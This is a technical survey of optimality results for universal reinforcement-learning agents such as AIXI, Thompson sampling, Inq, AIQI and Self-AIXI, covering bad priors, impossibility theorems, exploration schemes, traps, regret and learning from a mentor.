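The *Gödel prior*, which Leike added in his thesis, affects AIXItl, Hutter's bounded variant of AIXI, but not AIXI itself. AIXItl searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that a program never overstates the value of the policy it computes. It then follows the verified program that reports the highest value. Leike's altered computer does the same work as the original, but it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the formal system in which AIXItl looks for its proofs. If it ever found one, it would output a value of 2, which no policy can achieve.

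Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the search for a contradiction never succeeds, and the two computers always give the same results. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no such proof exists. AIXItl therefore verifies no programs and takes no actions. A longer life, more computing time, longer programs or longer proofs would not help.

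### Why prediction survives a bad choice of computer

Changing the universal computer has a limited effect on prediction. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, every environment keeps at least a tenth of its original weight, the same as lengthening its program by at most four bits. The bound on total forecast error is ln(1/w), so it rises by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. In the earlier example of one-step forecasts with w = 2^−100 and δ = 0.1, this adds about 115 bad steps to a bound of about 3,500.

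That guarantee is useful only over a long enough run. For a deterministic binary sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about as many errors as the sequence's shortest program has bits. If the computer has no programs shorter than m bits, the bound doesn't usefully limit errors in the first m predictions. So over a finite horizon, the choice of computer can matter for prediction too.

Action differs because, as in the earlier lever examples, an agent gets no evidence about an option it never tries. Under the dogmatic prior, the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1 after a million left pulls. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, under which the choice of computer changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant.

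One way to exclude bad priors would be to allow only natural computers, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable weighting of all universal computers according to how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen computer and some reference computer can each simulate the other with a short program. This moves the problem to the choice of the reference computer, and it would not exclude every dogmatic prior. A computer with a dogmatic prior can simulate the reference computer with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, and the reference computer can simulate it with a short program if the dogma is simple, as "always pull left" is.

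Even a natural prior would not make AIXI optimal in the limit, because Orseau's argument applies to every prior that gives each computable environment some weight.

### Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality as defences

Hutter defined AIXI to maximise expected reward under its prior, and none of these results shows that it fails to do so. Orseau himself wrote in 2013 that AIXI's behaviour, though sometimes suboptimal, "is still the most rational one". In the lever example, once the chance of success has fallen to 1/8, another pull of the right lever has an expected gain of 4/8 and an expected loss of 0.6 · 7/8, which is a net loss of 0.025 on average by the agent's own beliefs. Optimality in the limit requires the agent to accept such losses repeatedly.

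This argument is a sound defence of AIXI's decision to stop exploring. It gives much less support to the stronger claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is "universally optimal", because almost any behaviour can be defended the same way using the dogmatic prior. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant points out that almost all policies are Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so how much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior. Because of this dependence, Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's reward over the same weighted environments, also depends on the prior.

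Pareto optimality appears to avoid the problem, since its definition does not involve a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. A policy that beat AIXI in this sense would also have a higher weighted average, but AIXI already has the highest.

Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some history. Another environment reproduces the percepts in that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not Pareto dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only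 has to store one finite history and one action. A policy that always chooses the lever it has found to be worse is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is. Hutter had presented Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for optimality, and in this class it excludes no policy.

His stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. If a policy does slightly worse than AIXI in one environment and better in another, its gain can be at most its loss multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's prior weight to the second's. With weights of 2^−K(ν), a policy that does 0.0005 worse than AIXI in an environment with a 10-bit description could do up to 0.512 better in one with a 20-bit description. This criterion excludes most policies, but only because it weights environments by the prior. Leike shows that a policy satisfies it exactly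 when the policy maximizes expected value under the mixture at the start, which is how Hutter defined AIXI.

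## Which agents are optimal in the limit, and when can none exist?

AIXI fails in the limit because it stops exploring. An agent that never stops exploring loses reward each time it tests an unpromising option. Whether any agent can explore enough without exploring too much depends on how quickly its effective horizon grows and on whether it may choose actions at random.

### Three impossibility results

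In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter proved a three-part theorem about the class of all deterministic computable environments. The policies they consider are also deterministic, so the history determines the next action.

1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. Under the discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not a program can compute it.

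Parts 1 and 3 use the same construction. In the first environment, exploring never increases reward, so an optimal policy there must eventually give up long stretches of exploration. A second environment looks the same under that policy but contains a high reward that can be reached only by a long stretch of exploration.

For part 1, let the left lever pay 1/2 and the right lever pay 0. Call a run of right pulls long if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight that remains when it starts. With γ = 0.99, a long run has at least 29 pulls. At the start of a long run, the policy's value is at most 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value of 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many long runs.

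Let T be a step after the last of them. In the second environment the levers work the same way, except that after a long run starting at T or later, the right lever always gives reward 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and earns at most 1/2 per step. A policy that always pulls right from step T onwards starts receiving reward 1 while at least three-quarters of the weight remains, so its value is at least 3/4. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 at every step from T onwards. The discount function has to be computable because the second environment must compute how many pulls make a long run.

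Kim and Lee cite this theorem as ruling out strong ε-optimality for deterministic policies whenever ε is below 1/4. The proof as written covers only ε below 1/8, because a policy can also fail by making infinitely many long runs, each of which may produce a gap of only 1/8.

Part 2 can be proved with an environment that hides no reward. Given a computable policy, the environment runs the policy's program and gives reward 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for any other, so the gap is 1 at every step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, remark that a simple modification extends the argument to randomised policies. With two actions, the environment can give reward 1 for whichever action the policy is less likely to take, so the policy's expected reward is at most about half of what is available. The gap then stays near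 1/2 or above at every step, so a program with access to coin tosses cannot be weakly optimal either. This answers a question that Lattimore and Hutter had left open.

Lattimore and Hutter consider part 2 less damaging than it looks, because the environment that defeats a policy is about as complex as the policy itself, and most environments are not adversarial. They add that an environment containing other learning agents might be adversarial, which could lead to an arms race in complexity.

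For part 3, let the left lever give reward 1/2 and the right lever 1/4. Under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), the remaining weight Γ_t is 1/t, so about half of it lies between steps t and 2t. Suppose that, for infinitely many t, a policy pulls right at every step from t to 2t. In the first half of each such run, its gap is more than 1/16, and those steps make up a quarter of all steps up to 2t. The average gap is therefore at least 1/64 infinitely often, so the policy is not weakly optimal.

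A weakly optimal policy must eventually stop making such runs. In the second environment, a late enough run from t to 2t makes the right lever give a reward of 1 afterwards. Always pulling right therefore has a value of about 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/8, while the policy never gets more than 1/2, so its gap is about 1/8 or more at every late step. Testing is difficult here because each test must last as long as the agent's whole history so far, so even rare tests take up a fixed share of its time.

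### Exploring in bursts

Under geometric discounting, a test only has to cover a fixed number of steps, however old the agent is. Lattimore and Hutter use this to construct a weakly optimal policy. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and uses the first one that fits the history as its model. Most of the time it acts optimally for that model, but at each step n it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of exploration, in which it chooses actions by coin toss for log n steps. With natural logarithms, it starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps, and they take up about 95 steps in total.

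The bursts are necessary. If the agent explored for one step at a time, with probability 1/n at step n, it would still explore infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. But the chance of exploring at both n and n + 1 would be 1/(n(n + 1)), and these chances add up to only 1. The agent would therefore eventually stop exploring twice in a row, and after that could not find a reward that required two exploratory actions in a row.

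To see why the policy works, note that it changes its model only when the history contradicts the current one. It never moves past the true environment on the list, so the model settles after finitely many changes. Suppose the settled model's best plan were clearly worse than the truly best plan on a lasting fraction of steps. There are two ways this could happen:

- The model overrates its own plan. The agent then discovers the error by following that plan.
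- The model underrates the truly best plan. Because 1/n falls so slowly, infinitely many bursts start at steps where this is the case. Once the bursts are longer than the effective horizon, each has the same positive chance of copying the best plan for that long. With probability 1, one of them does, and the result contradicts the model.

Either way the model would have to change again, so the bad steps can make up only a vanishing fraction of all steps. The bursts also make up a vanishing fraction, so the average gap goes to zero.

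The wait can be extremely long. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step lies behind a lock that opens after 100 particular left-right choices in a row. Bursts become that long only around step 10^43. Even then, each burst has only about a 2^−100 chance of opening the lock, or one in 10^30. Only about ln n bursts occur by step n, so the typical wait is of the order of e^(2^100) steps.

Coin tosses are convenient here but not essential. Lattimore and Hutter explain that fixing a suitable random sequence in advance gives a deterministic policy with the same guarantee. No program can run either version, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. This obstacle disappears on smaller classes, such as deterministic finite-state Markov decision processes with rational rewards, where a program with access to coin tosses can run the policy.

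### How fast the horizon may grow

The proofs left a gap between constant horizons, which allow a weakly optimal policy, and horizons proportional to the agent's age t, which do not. Lattimore and Hutter conjectured that their positive result would extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, and their negative result to every computable discount whose horizon exceeds some fixed multiple of t for infinitely many t. They listed a complete classification as an open problem.

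In 2013, Lattimore largely settled the question of when a weakly optimal policy exists. The answer depends on whether the effective horizon, H_t(ε), grows more slowly than t. If H_t(ε)/t fails to go to zero for some ε, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. If the ratio goes to zero for every ε and the horizon never shrinks, a policy called BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class, including classes of random environments. BayesExp acts like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, then explores for a whole effective horizon. The threshold falls to zero slowly enough that the share of time spent exploring also goes to zero. This result confirmed Lattimore and Hutter's conjecture that adding bursts of exploration to AIXI would make it weakly optimal.

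The geometric and subgeometric discounts described earlier therefore allow a weakly optimal deterministic policy, while power discounting does not, because its horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

One proposed alternative to discounting is to sum rewards without weights and consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Lattimore and Hutter observe that all their negative results still hold in this setting, but their positive result does not.

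### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, explores without a fixed schedule. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to universal agents. The agent samples an environment from its current posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t), and then samples again. The tolerance ε_t falls to zero over time.

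In the earlier example, AIXI settled for a left lever that gives reward 0.6 and stopped testing a right lever that might start to give reward 1. After a failed pull at step 98, the agent's belief that the right lever has since started working rises towards 1/100, which is too low for AIXI to test it again. In about one of every 100 draws, Thompson sampling samples an environment in which the right lever works, so it eventually tests the lever again. It keeps doing so indefinitely, though less often after each failure.

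Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, for every discount function with a finite sum. The agent's posterior weights converge with probability 1. The environments it might still draw must therefore assign increasingly similar probabilities to the results of the agent's own behaviour, since otherwise new percepts would keep shifting the weights.

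The agent has a positive chance of drawing each of these environments, so its behaviour includes the optimal plan for each one. A finite set of them carries almost all the weight, and each environment in that set has weight at least w_min. If two environments' forecasts differ by D under one of the set's optimal plans, they differ by at least w_min² · D under the agent's actual behaviour. The weight is squared because the relevant stretch of time may include two draws. As disagreement about the agent's behaviour goes to zero, disagreement about each of these plans therefore does too.

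If the agent draws ρ while the true environment is μ, then

V*_μ ≈ (value of μ's best plan in ρ) ≤ V*_ρ ≈ (value of ρ's best plan in μ).

The agent is following ρ's best plan, so its value is nearly optimal. This holds with a probability that approaches 1, which is enough for optimality in mean. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it follows each plan for a whole horizon. In the lever example with γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 0.01, a test of the right lever lasts 44 steps, even though the first failed pull rules out the environment the agent sampled. Just after that pull, the gap is about 0.59. If the right lever never gives a reward, this gap recurs infinitely often with probability 1.

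Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 theorem concerns optimality in mean. The lever example shows that Thompson sampling can fail the weak criterion under the discount 1/(k(k+1)). At ε_t = 0.01, a test that starts at step t lasts 99t steps, and the average gap rises to about 0.3 by the end. Such tests keep recurring, but they become less likely at any given time, so the expected gap goes to zero.

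### Inq and the end of commitment

Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", avoids large gaps by never committing to a long exploration. Cohen and colleagues prove that if Inq's effective horizon is bounded, it is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones.

When it is not exploring, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI does. It explores by means of "expeditions". An expedition of length m is the m-step plan from which the agent expects to gain the most information, measured by how far its posterior weights are likely to move. At each step, for each m, Inq may start a new expedition or continue one that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the action that belongs to a particular expedition with probability

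ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain of the expedition)},

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1, since m possible expeditions of each length contribute at most 1/(m(m + 1)). The second makes Inq less likely to explore when it expects to learn little.

To complete an expedition of m steps, Inq must separately choose to follow it at each step. The chance of completing a three-step expedition is at most (1/36)³, or one in 46,656. However far the agent has got, it will probably abandon the expedition at the next step, so the expedition barely reduces its expected future reward.

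Expeditions nevertheless continue as long as they are informative. Inq completes an m-step expedition with probability at least ρ^m and then expects to gain at least ρ/η in information. The total information available cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues make this entropy finite by using prior weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), with a small ε > 0, instead of 2^−K(ν). The expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all time is therefore finite, so ρ goes to zero with probability 1.

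Since 1/(m²(m + 1)) is fixed for each m, ρ can go to zero only if the expected information gain does. The agent can then learn almost nothing more from any m-step plan, so Inq's forecasts become accurate even for plans it does not follow. AIXI's forecasts for such plans may never become accurate. Because the horizon is bounded, some fixed m covers all but a small part of the discount weight at every age. The Bayes-optimal plan is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and the chance of any exploration during the next m steps goes to zero.

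As with bursts, this process can take a very long time. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the proof relies on expeditions of 459 steps, and the probability of completing any given expedition is below one in 10^3665.

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq in small grid worlds with a single source of reward. On a 10-by-10 grid it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and on a 20-by-20 grid it matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling. They suggest that the Thompson agent often drew an environment whose reward was too far away for its planner to reach, and then moved at random. All the agents planned only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the discount weight at γ = 0.99, so the experiments compare exploration strategies rather than test the theorem.

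### Why random choice escapes the impossibility results

Inq can be strongly optimal even though part 1 of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem excludes strong optimality for every computable discount, including geometric ones, because the theorem covers only deterministic policies and Inq is randomised. If a deterministic policy is about to pull the wrong lever 29 times in a row, its value is already low when the run starts. A randomised policy's value is an average over future coin tosses, so an agent that will probably stop exploring at the next step has a nearly optimal value even if, by chance, it goes on to pull the wrong lever 29 times. According to Cohen and colleagues, the advantage of random choice is that the probability of exploring can go to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often.

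| Agent | Criterion it meets | Environments | Discounting | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration in bursts | Weak | All deterministic computable | Geometric | Yes, but a deterministic version exists |
| BayesExp | Weak | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than age | No |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | Any with a finite sum | Yes |
| Inq | Strong | All computable | Bounded horizon | Yes |

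None of these agents contradicts part 2, because no program can compute them for the class of all computable environments.

Part 3 also depends on policies being deterministic. In the environments used in its proof, a reward appears only after the agent has pulled the right lever from some step t to step 2t. Suppose an agent considers such a run at each power of two and divides it into K equal segments. Before each segment, it continues with probability q and otherwise returns to the left lever. At any moment it is committed to at most one segment, which carries no more than about 1/K of the remaining discount weight, so its gap is small when K is large and q is small. It completes the run with probability q^K. If K grows and q shrinks slowly enough that the agent completes the jth run with probability 1/j, the gap goes to zero, but the agent still completes infinitely many runs with probability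 1. Once it finds the reward, it can keep pulling right.

This policy is strongly optimal in those environments, even though the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. But it relies on mistakes within a segment losing little value. In other environments, a single step in the middle of a segment could lose most of the remaining value, so the agent would need to reconsider at every step, as Inq does. It would then be far too unlikely to complete a run whose length grows with its age.

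Whether any agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments with an unbounded horizon was an open question in 2019. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that none can. Inq's forecasts converge for each fixed number of steps ahead, but a growing horizon might lengthen faster than the range over which those forecasts are accurate.

### AIQI: from predicted returns to the infinite horizon

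All the agents so far consider explicit models of the environment. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts only its own returns. The return from step t is

R_t,H = (1 − γ) · (r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(H−1) r_(t+H−1)),

which AIQI rounds down to a multiple of 1/M. For each possible action, it uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to estimate the return it will get if it takes that action now and then goes on behaving as itself. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability τ it picks an action at random. It does no planning.

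The agent learns the return from step t only after H steps, so it cannot feed each return to its predictor before the next forecast. AIQI solves this with N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, so the return from its previous step is always complete before its next forecast.

A look-ahead of H steps is enough because the estimates concern AIQI's actual later behaviour, which is also the result of choosing the best action at every step. Let δ(h) be the most the agent could gain after history h by changing only its next action. The gap Δ to the optimal policy then satisfies

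Δ(h) ≤ δ(h) + γ · E[Δ(next history)],

where the expectation assumes that the agent takes the action for which its own value falls furthest below the optimal value. Applying the inequality L times gives

Δ(h) ≤ E[δ_0 + γ δ_1 + … + γ^(L−1) δ_(L−1)] + γ^L,

where δ_j is the possible gain from changing one action after j further steps. If the possible gain from a single change is small at each of these steps, the whole policy is close to optimal.

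These steps follow a better policy's choices, which AIQI may rarely make. But because AIQI explores at random, it takes any given one of the |A| possible actions with a probability of at least τ/|A|, so it has at least a fixed chance of making any particular sequence of L choices. The predictors' errors along such a sequence must therefore go to zero too. N has to be larger than H to leave room for a hypothetical sequence of this kind between one predicted return and the next.

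AIQI can explore one step at a time, rather than in bursts, because its exploration rate never falls. Even long sequences of exploratory actions therefore keep recurring. But this constant exploration also means AIQI is only strongly ε-optimal, whereas Inq's optimality gap goes to zero.

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires:

- an exploration rate τ of at most 0.0001
- at least 10,000 levels of return
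- a return horizon H of 917 steps
- a period N of at least 1,307 steps

A planner that knew its environment would need to look only 230 steps ahead to be within 0.1 of the optimal value. AIQI needs a longer horizon because its small errors can accumulate. Rounding, cutting off the return and random moves can together make a single choice worse by up to 0.0006, which adds up to as much as 0.06 over the discounted future. The proof allows another 0.02 for what happens after the first 391 steps and 0.02 for errors in the forecasts.

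The theorem doesn't limit how long the gap can take to fall to 0.1, because its proof relies on the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, which gives no rate of convergence. With two actions and the smallest permitted N, the proof requires the predictors' total variation distance from the truth to fall below about 10^−1,682, because it divides by the probability of a particular sequence of 391 exploratory choices. The actual gap may close much sooner.

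AIQI also eventually becomes close to Bayes-optimal. Kim and Lee prove that any policy that is strongly ε-optimal in every environment of a class eventually has a value within ε of the best achievable under any mixture of that class. So, on histories that AIQI produces, switching to AIXI would eventually raise expected value under AIXI's prior by at most about ε. Continued exploration can therefore sacrifice little expected value under a Bayesian agent's prior, even if that agent would not choose to explore.

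### The grain of truth

The theorem assumes that AIQI's predictors have a "grain of truth", meaning that in every environment of the class, each mixture gives positive weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. The corresponding condition for AIXI is only that its mixture includes the true environment. AIQI's returns also depend on its own later actions, which depend on its predictors, so the mixture must include a correct account of an agent that uses that same mixture.

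A mixture of all computable predictors need not meet this condition. AIQI's choices depend on the whole mixture, which is generally incomputable, so there may be no computable predictor that matches its returns exactly. Kim and Lee solve this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. If programs with such an oracle can estimate the environment, and the mixture contains every predictor they can estimate, then AIQI's own returns fall within the class. This requires that AIQI can break ties at random.

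The same approach applies to several interacting AIQI agents, because each can treat the others as part of its environment. If each has a grain of truth, their policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

### Repairing the proof for Self-AIXI

AIQI is based on Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of environments, ξ, and a mixture of policies it might be following, ζ. It estimates the value of each action by assuming that ζ will choose its later actions in ξ, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-AIXI therefore predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through future plans as AIXI does.

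The original proof that Self-AIXI is optimal in the limit relied on extra assumptions, including "off-policy sensibility", which Cole Wyeth criticised as unjustified. Kim and Lee add random exploration at a fixed rate τ to the agent. If ξ contains the true environment and ζ contains Self-AIXI's actual policy, their combined forecasts merge with the true probabilities over the whole infinite future along the agent's own history.

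The proof must then cover actions that the agent rarely takes. The forecasts' error after the next steps, averaged over the possible steps, is at most twice the error before them. Dividing by the probability of the exploratory actions gives a bound along any chosen sequence, and the argument continues as for AIQI. Self-AIXI needs no waiting period between forecasts because it observes each action and percept immediately. The result is again strong ε-optimality, where ε depends on τ. The repair removes the special assumptions, but it still requires a grain of truth and applies to a modified agent.

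### Limits on discounting, and the experiments

Kim and Lee extend their results from geometric discounting to discount functions that fall at least as steeply. The ratio γ_(t+1)/γ_t must eventually stay below some fixed number λ less than 1, which keeps the effective horizon bounded. Subgeometric and power discounting don't meet this condition, because their ratios approach 1. The case of an agent whose horizon grows without limit therefore remains open for AIQI, as it does for Inq.

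Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI that predicts returns with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many models of a sequence. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that uses context tree weighting to model the environment and plans by simulating possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified form of poker, and finding a goal on a 4-by-4 grid. Over eight runs of each task, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, mainly because it does not plan. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on these tasks when given far more computation.

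These runs do not test the theorem. They used N = H, with horizons of 2, 4 and 12 steps, but the theorem requires N > H. They also had only 9 or 13 levels of return. The theorem requires at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) levels, which is more than 9 for every ε up to 1, so the theorem would give no guarantee in the two games even with a longer period.

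## What does an agent lose on the way to the limit?

An agent that is optimal in the limit never stops exploring, and some experiments have effects it cannot undo. The limit criteria do not measure the lasting loss from such an experiment, because they compare the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent that meets these criteria can still lose almost all the reward it could have earned by following the best policy from the first step.

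### Traps

A trap is a low-reward situation that the agent cannot escape. An agent in a trap has a gap of zero whatever it does, because no policy could do better from there.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.9 until the agent first pulls the right lever. That pull fixes every reward from then on, at 1 in the heaven environment and at 0 in the hell environment. An agent that never pulls right has a gap of 0.1 forever in heaven. To meet any of the three limit criteria in both environments, it must eventually pull right with probability 1. The two environments look identical until that pull, so the agent also pulls right in hell.

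If the pull comes at step 100, the agent in hell has collected 89.1 by then and collects nothing more. Over a million steps it averages less than 0.0001 per step, yet its gap is exactly zero from step 101 onwards. A cautious agent that always pulls left collects 0.9 per step, or 900,000 in total, but it is not optimal in the limit because in heaven it would forgo 0.1 per step forever.

AIXI pulls the right lever only if it gives heaven a probability of at least 0.9, whatever its discount function. At lower probabilities, it stays with the left lever and fails the limit criteria in heaven. Leike states the general dilemma in wording he credits to Toby Ord: an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

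### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a version of this dilemma for all computable environments. They call an event "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, some situation that a program can recognise must recur infinitely often, and following some computable plan for k steps from there must cause the event with probability above some ε > 0, with the same k and ε every time.

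The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. With probability 1, every event either happens or is accessible only finitely many times. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". A second theorem covers weak optimality, for events that remain accessible on a lasting fraction of steps.

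The proof shows that such an agent follows every computable plan from every recurring situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely often. Suppose it completed some plan only n times. Another computable environment behaves like the true one until the agent completes the plan once more, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never receives those rewards, and its value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. Whenever it is one step from completing the plan again, the optimal value in the other environment is 1, which exceeds the agent's value by at least that amount. An induction on the length of the plan shows that the agent would be in this position infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality.

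If one of these plans is dangerous, each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1/1000, this bound falls below 1% after 4,603 attempts.

The no-heaven assumption matters because an agent that already earns nearly 1 per step has little to gain from further tests. If the left lever in the example gave 1 instead of 0.9, always pulling left would be optimal in both environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when a heaven is available, so these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption.

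Incapacitation, the theorem's second possibility, includes harmless cases. If the dangerous lever breaks before the agent pulls it, destruction becomes inaccessible and the agent loses nothing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to destroy itself. The theorem also doesn't cover dangers that fade with repetition. If the nth pull of a lever destroys the agent with probability 2^−n, the agent survives infinitely many pulls with probability 0.29.

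Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls that as a child he could not rule out that he would fly if he leapt from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

### Regret and recovery

Regret measures the loss from the first step. The regret of policy π after m steps in environment μ is

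R_m(π, μ) = max_π′ E[r_1 + … + r_m under π′] − E[r_1 + … + r_m under π].

Regret gives all rewards equal weight and is measured against the best policy π′ starting at step 1, rather than from the agent's current position. After a million steps, the agent that pulls right at step 100 has a regret of about 899,911 in the hell environment, and the cautious agent has a regret of 100,000 in heaven.

Regret is sublinear if R_m/m goes to zero, which means that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some agent has sublinear regret in every environment in the class. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, because it contains pairs of environments, such as heaven and hell, where no agent has sublinear regret in both.

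Leike restores the guarantee by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An environment is recoverable if

sup_π |E[V*_μ(h) after t − 1 steps of the optimal policy] − E[V*_μ(h) after t − 1 steps of π]| → 0 as t → ∞.

Here sup_π means the largest difference over all policies π. In a recoverable environment, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the optimal policy loses a share of the value still available that shrinks to zero as t grows. Hell is not recoverable because the difference stays at 0.9.

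Leike proves that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment has sublinear regret there, if the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every weight is positive. Otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid mistakes at steps with zero weight.
- The weights never increase. If they swing up and down, the agent can make costly mistakes whenever they are low.
- The effective horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t, for every ε. If it grew in proportion to t, the agent could spend a fixed share of its life exploring, again and again.

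Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, so under these conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in the class.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability a very strong assumption. Suppose every reward is 1, except that a wrong action sends the agent to a waiting room for ten steps, where it gets no reward. With γ = 0.99, those ten steps account for about 9.6% of the remaining discount weight at every age, so the environment is not recoverable. Under the subgeometric discount e^(−√t)/√t, they account for about 0.5% at step 1,000,000, and the share keeps falling. The horizon therefore has to grow for mistakes like this to become negligible, but it has to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

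Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) attributes this to the short-sightedness of discounting. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 on its first pull but fixes every later reward, from either lever, at 0.5. With γ = 0.7, pulling the second lever has a value of 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.6 for always pulling the first, so the optimal discounted policy pulls the second lever at once. The best policy for m steps pulls it only on the last step, so the discounted policy's regret is 0.1m − 0.1.

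### What sublinear regret leaves open

Sublinear regret does not bound an agent's loss at any particular time step. If average regret after m steps is 1/ln(ln m), regret is sublinear, but the average is still 0.38 after a million steps and 0.30 after 10^12. An agent can also waste any finite initial period and still have sublinear regret, provided it can recover afterwards.

The proof of Leike's theorem contains an explicit bound with one unknown in it. Let t_0 be a step from which the agent's expected discounted shortfall always stays below ε, whichever policy we compare it with. Then

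R_m ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H_m(ε).

With ε = 0.01, the effective horizon after a million steps under the subgeometric discount is 9,232, and the second and third terms add at most about 19,400 to the regret, or 2% of the maximum. The first term depends on t_0, which the theorem does not specify. If t_0 is a million or more, the bound is useless at a million steps.

Narrower classes of environments have known rates of regret growth. For k levers with fixed but unknown average rewards, worst-case regret over m steps grows as √(km). With two levers and a million steps, that is about 1,400, up to a constant factor. Leike also cites a rate of roughly m^(2/3) for a countable class of ways to summarise the history as a state, provided that the agent can always get from one state to another.

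### Learning from a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose to leave exploration to a mentor, such as a human who knows which actions are dangerous. Their agent, Mentee, keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it hands the choice of action to the mentor with probability

β = Σ_m Σ_(k<m) 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · (expected information gain)},

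where η is a constant. The information gain is what Mentee expected to learn, k steps ago, from following the mentor for m steps. The rule closely resembles Inq's, except that Inq chooses its own experiments. When Mentee does not defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Suppose the effective horizon is bounded and the mixtures include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Then, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero, and its value is eventually at least about as high as the mentor's. As with Inq, the agent's finite initial uncertainty limits how much it can learn. Its forecasts for the mentor's policy therefore become accurate, and it would detect if that policy were better than its own.

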